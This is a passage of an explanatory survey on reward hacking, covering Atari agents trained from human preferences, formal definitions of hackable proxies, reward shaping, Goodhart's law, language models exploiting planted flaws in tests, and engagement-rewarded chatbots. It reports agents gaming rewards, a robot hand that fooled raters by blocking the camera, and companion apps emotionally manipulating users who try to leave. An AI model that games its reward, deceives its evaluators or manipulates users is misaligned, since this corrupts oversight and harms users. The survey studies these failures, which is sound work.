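Ibarz and colleagues attribute these failures to imprecise timing in the predicted reward. It usually matched the true reward fairly well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. An agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late, for example by repeatedly triggering it without completing the action it was meant to reward.

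The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the predictor was frozen. If raters keep comparing clips, an exploit appears in the clips once the agent uses it often, and they can mark it down. This corrects the reward in the same way as ranking an idle Breakout game last, but nobody has to foresee the exploit. Even with continuing feedback, though, the score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

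Agents trained on a frozen reward don't always exploit it. Six of the nine games showed no such collapse, and the agents that Bayesian REX trained on a fixed reward reached about 390 points in Breakout.

Ibarz and colleagues also hid the endings of episodes, which caused a problem in Seaquest. The player's submarine has to surface for air or the game ends, but the agent never learned to surface, because the penalty for the game ending was small and staying down gave it more time to shoot enemies. Hiding the endings removes an accidental reward for survival, but the designer then has to decide how much to reward survival.

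### When the raters reward the wrong thing

Continuing to ask people helps only if their answers reflect the intended objective. In Breakout, the agent that learned from human raters did clearly worse than the one that learned from comparisons based on the score. Ibarz and colleagues found that the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could therefore sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart, which is almost the reverse of what the idle player does. The raters may not have been careless, since the 2017 instructions for Breakout put hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks.

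In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters tried to help by marking down clips in which the player died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. This made the agent passive. The raters also seemed to favour clips of the agent exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

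The standard remedy for bad labels is to assume that raters sometimes answer at random. Both studies set that chance at 10 per cent, which keeps the predictor from trusting any one comparison too much. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5 to 10 per cent, which did little harm in most games. But a consistent preference for hitting the ball isn't random, so the remedy doesn't correct it, and with more labels the predictor only learns it more accurately. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that inference can be poor when the model doesn't account for how a rater's judgements are biased.

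Raters can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. An agent found this policy in training, unlike the idle Breakout player's. The reward predictor had correctly learned what the raters approved of, and more comparisons from the same view would have reinforced the trick. OpenAI's researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth.

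## When does optimising a proxy reward make the real outcome worse?

Optimising a proxy reward makes the real outcome worse when training leads the agent to a policy that the proxy ranks too highly. Almost every proxy does this for some policies. Whether an agent reaches one depends on how hard it optimises and how far its behaviour can move from what the designer intended.

### A definition of hackability

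Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the proxy reward with a *true reward*, a reward function that captures the intended objective exactly. Designers rarely have one, but assuming that it exists allows proofs about how a proxy can go wrong. Write $J(\pi)$ for the return that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

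$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable if no such change exists. A change that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged doesn't count.

Take three Breakout policies from Brown and colleagues' tests: the idle player that never serves, the weakest of the four saved agents and the strongest. Let the game score be the true reward. The table below adds two proxies, the number of steps survived and an invented bonus of 1 for the first brick broken in a game. (It assumes that both agents always break at least one brick.)

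| Policy | Score | Steps survived | First-brick bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Weak | 1.9 | 203 | 1 |
| Strong | 41.2 | 1,021 | 1 |

Survival time is hackable because switching from the strong policy to the idle one raises it from 1,021 to 7,000 steps but lowers the score from 41.2 to 0. If the software serves the ball, the agent can no longer idle on the frozen screen, and only the weak and strong policies remain. Survival time is then unhackable because the strong policy both scores higher and survives longer than the weak one. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on which policies the agent can choose from.

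The first-brick bonus is unhackable on all three policies because a worse player never earns more from it than a better one. It is still a poor reward, because the weak and strong players earn the same bonus.

A reward can leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it rewards the robot more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more to the owner. Roughly, the total value of what the proxy omits must not exceed the value of any single thing it includes.

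### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The first-brick bonus becomes hackable once the agent can choose between policies at random. A fourth player could flip a coin before each game, then play the strong policy on heads and idle on tails. It would average 20.6 points and a bonus of 0.5. Switching from this player to the weak policy raises the bonus to 1 but lowers the score to 1.9.

The same method works on nearly any proxy, and Skalse and colleagues use it in a proof. They consider a proxy that is unhackable and not constant, and a mixture that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst policy otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both the true return and the proxy return rise smoothly from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy therefore matches the mixture's true return at some $\lambda = \alpha$ and its proxy return at some $\lambda = \beta$.

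If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ for a policy, a mixture with a weight halfway between them has a higher return than that policy on one reward and a lower return on the other, so the proxy is hackable. For the weak Breakout policy, $\alpha$ is 1.9/41.2, or about 0.05, and $\beta$ is 1. The halfway mixture plays the strong policy about 52 per cent of the time, so it gets a much higher score than the weak policy but a lower bonus. The proxy is unhackable only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for every policy, in which case it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

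Atari agents don't flip a coin at the start of a game. They choose an action at each step, with probabilities that depend on the screen. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for these policies, using the fact that a return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Imagine the achievable visit counts as an area on a map, with each reward function as a compass direction in which the return climbs. If the true return climbs to the north and the proxy return to the north-east, a step east and slightly south gains on the proxy and loses on the true return. Such a step exists unless the two directions coincide.

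Even among nearly optimal policies, changing from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while making the real outcome worse. The same is true among nearly deterministic policies, which take one action almost all the time.

A finite set of policies is different because it consists of separate points on the map, so turning the proxy's direction slightly may give two policies equal proxy reward without ranking any pair in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This covers the set of all deterministic policies in a game with finitely many states. The designer's proxy may still be hackable, as survival time is on a set of three policies.

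### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The theorem allows a proxy that differs from the true reward as long as it ranks all policies the same way. A designer can build one on purpose. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide the agent while it learns. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward has the form

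$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the *potential*, is any function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal.

To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over a whole run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every policy that starts there gets the same total.

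In Breakout, a designer might want to reward the agent for bringing the paddle under the ball, because an untrained agent rarely breaks a brick. A plain reward of 10 for each approach would encourage the agent to move away and come back repeatedly. If the designer instead gives the position under the ball a potential of 10 and the position away from it 0, and rewards changes in potential, this incentive disappears. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving under the ball gives a reward of $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$, and moving away on the next step gives $-10$. The discounted total for the round trip is $9.9 - 0.99 \times 10 = 0$.

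*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive extra reward. The guarantee is only that no policy can raise its total by looping.

Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaping to extra rewards that lack this form. They also prove that no other form can give a general guarantee. As *Robusta* (2021) restates the result, for any other extra reward there is some environment and original reward for which no policy that is best after shaping was best before.

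A living bonus of $b$ per step almost has this form. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant potential of $-100b$ gives $0.99 \times (-100b) + 100b = b$ at every step. But *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential of every final state must be zero in tasks with finite episodes, such as a game of Breakout. The step into game over should therefore give a reward of $100b$. An ordinary living bonus omits this reward, which is why dying carried a penalty of $100b$ in the earlier calculation.

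If the potential reflects a wrong idea of progress, the shaping reward may misdirect the agent for a while, but it doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward. This also means that shaping doesn't correct a flawed original reward. If the agent is rewarded for survival in Breakout, never serving the ball remains the best policy even after the designer adds a well-formed shaping reward.

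### What hackability says about likelihood

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and Breakout with clipped rewards is an example. Clipping counts every brick as 1. A player who breaks one brick in each of the six rows, as in digging a tunnel, gets a clipped reward of 6 and a score of 24. A player who breaks seven bricks from the lowest rows gets 7 on both measures. The two measures rank these players in opposite orders, so the clipped reward is hackable with respect to the score. Yet DQN, trained on the clipped reward, averaged 401 points and dug tunnels.

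Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, however unlikely an agent is to go from one to the other. It also doesn't distinguish between moving towards a higher proxy reward and moving towards a higher true reward. Skalse and colleagues think that complicated behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is mostly harmless, because an agent trained on the proxy would never learn it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. Simple behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is more worrying, because an agent may start with it and then do worse on the true reward as it improves on the proxy.

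They concede that their definition may be too strict, and suggest counting only pairs of policies whose true returns differ by more than some margin, or weighting pairs by how likely training is to meet them. The weighting requires knowing how a learning algorithm moves from policy to policy, which is poorly understood in deep reinforcement learning. Since a learned reward is almost certainly hackable, they recommend treating it as a tool for producing a policy, and checking that policy before deploying it.

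### Why correlation is not enough

Designers usually choose a proxy because it rises and falls with what they want. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the four saved Breakout agents' average scores and average game lengths have a correlation of 0.98. Adding the idle player, which scored 0 points in 7,000 steps, changes the correlation to −0.46. The first figure was accurate for the four saved agents, but they didn't include one that a survival reward would favour.

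Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, which stands for the behaviour that the designer had in mind, such as ordinary human driving. A reward $\tilde R$ is a reasonable proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy meets:

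$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \text{mean}(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \times \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, which puts the two rewards on the same scale. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

The correlation requirement rules out rewards that were never sensible. If a designer rewarded an agent for the opposite of the true reward, the outcome would be terrible, but few people would call it hacking. The base policy, which is the behaviour the designer started from, also sets a threshold for failure. An agent that does better than the base policy hasn't hacked its reward, even if it falls short of the best possible play.

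*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw and colleagues' definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. For example, DQN's clipped reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but an agent that scores 401 has not hacked it under Laidlaw and colleagues' if the base policy is an ordinary human player, who scores about 31. Whether an agent counts as hacking the reward therefore depends on the base policy, and a designer who picks a weak one will find less hacking.

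Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. They then trained agents on the proxy alone and measured the true reward. Units differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Setting | What the proxy gets wrong | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
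| Pandemic policy | Omits political cost | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts saving money on insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | Uses a smaller, less reliable reward model | 16.4 | 9.2 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing where all plants look watered | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 |

In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a fair measure of traffic flow as long as everybody drives normally. The agent raised the average by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data from normal driving contained almost no evidence about how well average speed measures traffic flow when they do.

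How far can an agent safely move from the base policy? Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\Delta$ terms are the gains over the base policy. $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's, and it grows very quickly when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did.

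If the proxy return has risen by one standard deviation and the correlation is 0.98, the bound guarantees that the true return has also improved as long as $\chi^2$ is below about 25. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3. The bound doesn't apply at any correlation if the new policy does something that the base policy never does. For example, a base policy that always serves immediately gives no information about staying on the frozen screen.

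Penalising distance from the base policy during training prevented hacking in all five settings, and the agents earned more true reward than the base policy. However, these results use the best of several penalty strengths. In an ordinary task, a designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble picking the best strength.

### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a paper on British monetary policy. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, to mean that the true return first rises and then falls as an agent optimises the proxy harder.

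The point at which optimising a proxy reward starts to make the real outcome worse has a geometric explanation, which an invented racing game can illustrate. An agent has ten minutes to drive laps, which take two minutes each, and do tricks, which take one minute each. The designer wants laps, but the proxy reward gives 1 point for each lap or trick.

1. At first the agent wastes most of its time. It can improve by doing more of both, so points and laps rise together.
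2. After about 3.3 laps and 3.3 tricks, it has no spare time left. It has 6.7 points.
3. It can now gain points only by giving up a lap for two tricks. Each swap adds a point and loses a lap.
4. It ends with 10 tricks, 10 points and no laps.

During the first stage, raising the proxy also raises the true reward, so data from that stage cannot show the problem. The problem starts when the agent reaches a limit on what is possible and has to trade one thing for another. Karwowski and colleagues show that the set of achievable visit counts always has flat boundaries like the ten-minute limit. An agent that follows the steepest increase in the proxy changes direction each time it meets a boundary, and each new direction may lower the true reward. The risk is greater when the two rewards point in very different directions, and it grows as optimisation continues.

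One study tested how often optimising a proxy reduces the true return, using small artificial environments that included grids, random networks of up to 512 states and branching trees. In each environment, it blended two random reward functions in different proportions to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return fell at some point in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random and the study counted any drop, however small. But the result shows that optimising a proxy can reduce the true return even without an elaborate game that has bugs. About four in five proxies caused no drop, although nearly all of them would be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

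The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest possible angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward, then stops training once the proxy return gained per unit of change in visit counts falls below $\sin\theta$ times the size of the proxy reward. In the racing example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy return rises by 1.41 per unit at first and by 0.45 once time runs out, so the rule stops the agent at 3.3 laps.

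That is better than none, but the best possible is 5. Karwowski and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their experiments, where the rule prevented every drop but gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would start to fall, even if most would keep rising. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

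### More capable agents and sudden changes

If optimising a flawed reward harder makes the real outcome worse, more capable agents should do more damage with the same reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine proxies in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest, and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

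| Environment | Proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
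| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. When they rewarded average speed in traffic, the smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway while slowing the other cars a little. The larger ones stopped on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the stranded passengers' commutes became extremely long.

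A designer extrapolating the trend would have found no warning in the results for smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their choices with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

They also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once at the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower at the later point but still strongly positive, even in cases where the true reward had fallen. This is possible because the correlation only compares runs of the same policy. Runs with higher proxy reward can still tend to have higher true reward, even if all of them have lower true reward than an earlier policy's runs.

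In the insulin case, whether optimising the proxy makes the real outcome worse depends on what the designer counts as the real outcome. Pan and colleagues take the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, so their true reward measures expected cost and their proxy measures health risk. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that put cost first, so an agent that failed one test might have done well on the other.

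Of these environments, Riverraid is the closest to Breakout and Space Invaders. The player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but still scored more, because they steered better and survived longer, and a plane that keeps flying collects points for passing checkpoints. As in Space Invaders, surviving took some skill and earned the agent points.

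Some of the agents got around this by exploiting a simulator bug that could halt the plane at the start of the level while time went on, so they could stay alive without flying anywhere. Unlike the hand-written idle Breakout player, these agents found their exploit in training, which is good evidence that an agent can learn to sit still in an Atari game when its reward favours survival.

Pan and colleagues also tested kinds of capability other than network size. In a second Riverraid experiment, they varied the length of training. The true reward valued survival and smooth flying, and the proxy put too little weight on smoothness. As training went on, the true reward rose and then fell, which fits Karwowski and colleagues' definition of Goodhart's law. The table shows no drop for this kind of proxy because it covers only changes in network size. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent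 finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, better information about infections had a similar but slight effect.

### Specification gaming by current language models

Recent evidence comes mostly from language models. In May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published a suite of tests with eight settings, five of which involve no coding. Each setting gives a fully trained model a chance to game the task, for example by recording invalid sales to reach a quota. Every model they tested did so at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 gamed the tasks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

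The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reasoning training increases specification gaming. In this training, a model works through problems at length and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first this training. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a model that had exploited 10 per cent of its opportunities before the training would exploit between 13 and 27 per cent after it. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The training problems were largely mathematics and code, which may explain the difference.

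Some of the increase may be due to ability. The models without reasoning training sometimes did not get far enough in the more complicated settings to have anything to exploit. The smallest increase, 32 per cent, came from a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, so that pair was a weaker comparison. Letting a model reason for longer during the test had a much smaller effect. All six models compared gamed the task more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed the task at least as often with no reasoning.

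Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text-based games to play and access to a simulated set of files, and planted exploits in these environments. Because they knew where each exploit was, a program could record its use automatically, and nobody had to judge the model's intentions. On average across 21 games and 12 models, models used at least one exploit in 17.2 per cent of three-game series. They used flaws in a game's code most often, at 34.8 per cent, and tampered with an opponent's instructions least often, at 3.8 per cent.

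In smaller experiments with five of the models, Roth and colleagues found that most used exploits more often as the games got harder. Forbidding exploits in the instructions reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and two models used exploits less often when told this. Three models played a word game ten times in a row with memory of the earlier games. Once a model had used the exploit, it almost always used it again.

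These figures don't support a simple rule that stronger models cheat more. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average rate, 8.5 per cent, and its smaller version had 10 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the largest share of games in which it used no exploit, and its rate was only 9.5 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 28.5 per cent, and won fewer honest games than most. Models from different developers also differ in many other ways, probably including how hard the developer tried to train this behaviour out of them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of one kind of training by comparing models before and after it.

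Both studies planted the exploits, so their rates measure how often a model takes an available exploit, not how often real tasks contain one. Roth and colleagues also count reading a hidden solution as an exploit, even if the model never uses it.

Small Atari agents are a limited guide to how language models exploit rewards. The Riverraid agents had to halt the plane by chance before they could learn that this increased their reward, and then needed many repetitions before it became a habit. A language model can read the scoring code and use a flaw the first time it sees one, even in a task it never trained on. The Atari results are therefore more useful for working out which behaviour a reward encourages than for predicting how soon a language model will find it. The remedies also differ. Telling a language model not to cheat reduces exploits, but someone training a Breakout agent can forbid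 a behaviour only by changing the reward or the game.

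## What happens when a chatbot is rewarded for length?

A chatbot rewarded for length usually produces longer conversations or answers, and sometimes better ones. There is less evidence that this harms users, and most of it is indirect, because studies of these chatbots mostly measured how much people used the chatbot, not how it affected them.

A conversation has no built-in score, and what counts as success depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants a train time needs one short reply, while someone who wants company may be happy to talk for an hour. The result may also not be clear until later, such as when a user acts on job advice weeks after the conversation. Only people can judge whether a conversation was good, but a program can count turns and words, which makes length a tempting reward for the same reason as episode length in Atari.

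Designers disagree on whether length should count for or against a chatbot. In systems that book a table or find a bus, each turn usually lowers the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) states the assumption as "shorter dialogue is better". *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) uses a reward of 20 for success minus the number of turns, with a limit of 25 turns. If the system can end the conversation itself, giving up after one turn earns −1, while helping a slow caller succeed in 22 turns earns −2. The same problem arises when a penalty per step makes an Atari agent score higher by dying early. A larger gap between the rewards for success and failure makes this less likely. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) gives 30 for success, −10 for failure and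 −1 per turn. Giving up at once then earns −11, so success earns more in any conversation shorter than 41 turns.

### Early chatbots and the number of turns

Social chatbots have no booking to complete, and their designers have tended to treat a long conversation as a good sign. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used conversation length to evaluate their chatbot, but not to train it. In training, two copies of the chatbot talked to each other, and a reply earned more reward if it was hard to answer with a stock phrase such as "I don't know", added something new and followed from what came before. They counted a conversation as over when one copy gave a dull reply or nearly repeated itself.

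By this measure, conversations lasted 2.68 turns on average with a standard model, 3.40 with the improved model that Li and colleagues started from, and 4.48 after reinforcement learning. Human judges compared conversations from the last two models, all five turns long so that judges couldn't simply choose the longer one. They preferred the trained chatbot's conversations 72 per cent of the time and the other's 12 per cent. When they judged single replies, they preferred the trained chatbot's 40 per cent of the time and the other's 36 per cent.

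The trained chatbot tended to end its replies with a question, which prompts the other speaker to respond. It also got into loops, such as one in which two copies of the chatbot kept asking each other's name and age. That loop ran through several different lines, so a check for a speaker repeating its own last line would miss it. Such a loop could go on indefinitely, like a Breakout ball on a path that never hits a brick, so Li and colleagues had capped the conversations at fewer than eight turns.

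Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put conversation length into the reward itself, as one of seven parts with a weight of about 12 per cent. In a conversation of $N$ utterances, utterance $n$ earned

$$\gamma^{N-n} N$$

With the discount factor of 0.5, the ninth utterance in a conversation of ten receives a reward of 5 and the first receives about 0.02. Most of the credit for a long conversation therefore goes to the utterances just before it ended, which seem unlikely to explain why it lasted.

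The chatbots learned from 14,232 recorded exchanges with people. One version, trained only to maximise the reward, asked a question in every turn and always used all 30 words it was allowed, often without making sense. It asked questions because the reward gave 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark. Its long replies are harder to explain, because none of the seven parts of the reward counted the chatbot's own words. Other versions were also penalised for moving away from the language of the original model, and they spoke more plausibly. People rated them 14.0 to 14.7 in total on five seven-point scales, compared with 11.9 for the first version.

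Jaques and colleagues also trained eight chatbots on one reward each, all with the penalty. The chatbot rewarded for conversation length had a total rating of 13.6, with a margin of error of 1.8. That was near the middle of the range, which ran from 12.4 to 15.4 for the chatbot rewarded for positive sentiment in the user's messages. This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that rewarding conversation length did much good or harm.

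### The Chai experiment

A much larger test took place on an app run by Chai Research, where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used records of past chats to train small reward models that predicted how a user would react to a reply. When a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward. The chatbot itself didn't learn anything, so its behaviour could shift only towards replies it was already fairly likely to write.

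The researchers compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. They tested each on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared the results with those of a group that had no reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
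|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three rewards, the one for carrying on produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in *retention*, the share of users who come back, so a company choosing by conversation length would have picked the worst one for keeping its users. The reward for accepting the reply barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real.

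This weakens the paper's own headline. Its abstract reports that conversations grew by up to 70 per cent and that this "translates to" a gain of more than 30 per cent in retention. In the thirty-day test, though, the 30 per cent gain came with conversations that were only 17 per cent longer. (The paper is also unfinished in places, with an "X" where some numbers should be.)

Conversation length also depends on things other than what the replies say. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent. Many other conversations stopped at exactly 70 messages because that was the daily limit for people who didn't pay.

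Irvine and colleagues' experiment shows that selecting replies for engagement makes people talk longer and come back more often. The experiment did not measure users' well-being, so this could mean that users enjoyed the conversations or that they found them hard to give up.

Longer sessions did not go with more frequent visits in another chatbot too, Microsoft's Zo. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and that the most frequent visitors had shorter ones. These are correlations, and some people may have had one long conversation just to see what Zo could do.

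Engagement has since become an explicit training goal at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind the company's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team found signals from users too noisy to serve as the main reward, but used predictions of whether a user would continue within ten minutes to choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8 per cent on a measure of breadth and 19.4 per cent on a measure of depth. The chatbots also became better at following the instructions for their characters. The tests were too short to show how regular use affects people.

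### Evidence of harm from longer use

A chatbot can prolong a conversation by interfering when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined replies to 1,200 farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found recurring patterns of emotional manipulation. It also tested, in experiments with simulated chats, whether such replies keep people writing, and considered curiosity and anger as possible reasons. An angry message adds as much to a conversation's length as a happy one. An audit like this can't show whether somebody wrote the manipulative replies on purpose or a reward for engagement produced them.

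Other studies followed users over weeks or months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) was a four-week randomised study. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot, even when the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This association doesn't establish that chatbot use caused these outcomes, because people who were getting lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. When the researchers controlled for daily time, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks.

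*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of the same people at two points in time, reports that sustained use predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start also had higher odds of still using it later (odds ratio 1.95). Because nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot, the heaviest users may have differed in other ways.

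The strongest causal evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They directly adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions of it, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

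In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. They also became more inclined to look for AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it, which also occurs with gambling and drugs. If they are right, a user coming back is weak evidence that they enjoyed the last visit.

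The trial found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks, but that doesn't mean it found harm. It shows that a chatbot can increase users' attachment without measurably benefiting them. Because the trial varied the chatbot's warmth and not its reward, it doesn't show that a reward for length would produce such a chatbot. Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

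However, some evidence suggests that companion chatbots don't always form a habit, and that word games, which are generally considered harmless, can form a stronger one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), half the participants were asked to talk to a companion chatbot every day and the other half to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had carried on for at least a few days, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Only 6 were still talking to the chatbot, while 26 were still playing word games.

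### Longer answers

Answer length is a different measure from conversation length, and designers seldom reward it on purpose. It usually gets into the reward through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language-model version of the method that Christiano and colleagues tried on Atari. People or programs compare answers instead of clips of play. If the answers they prefer are often longer, the reward model can learn to favour length itself.

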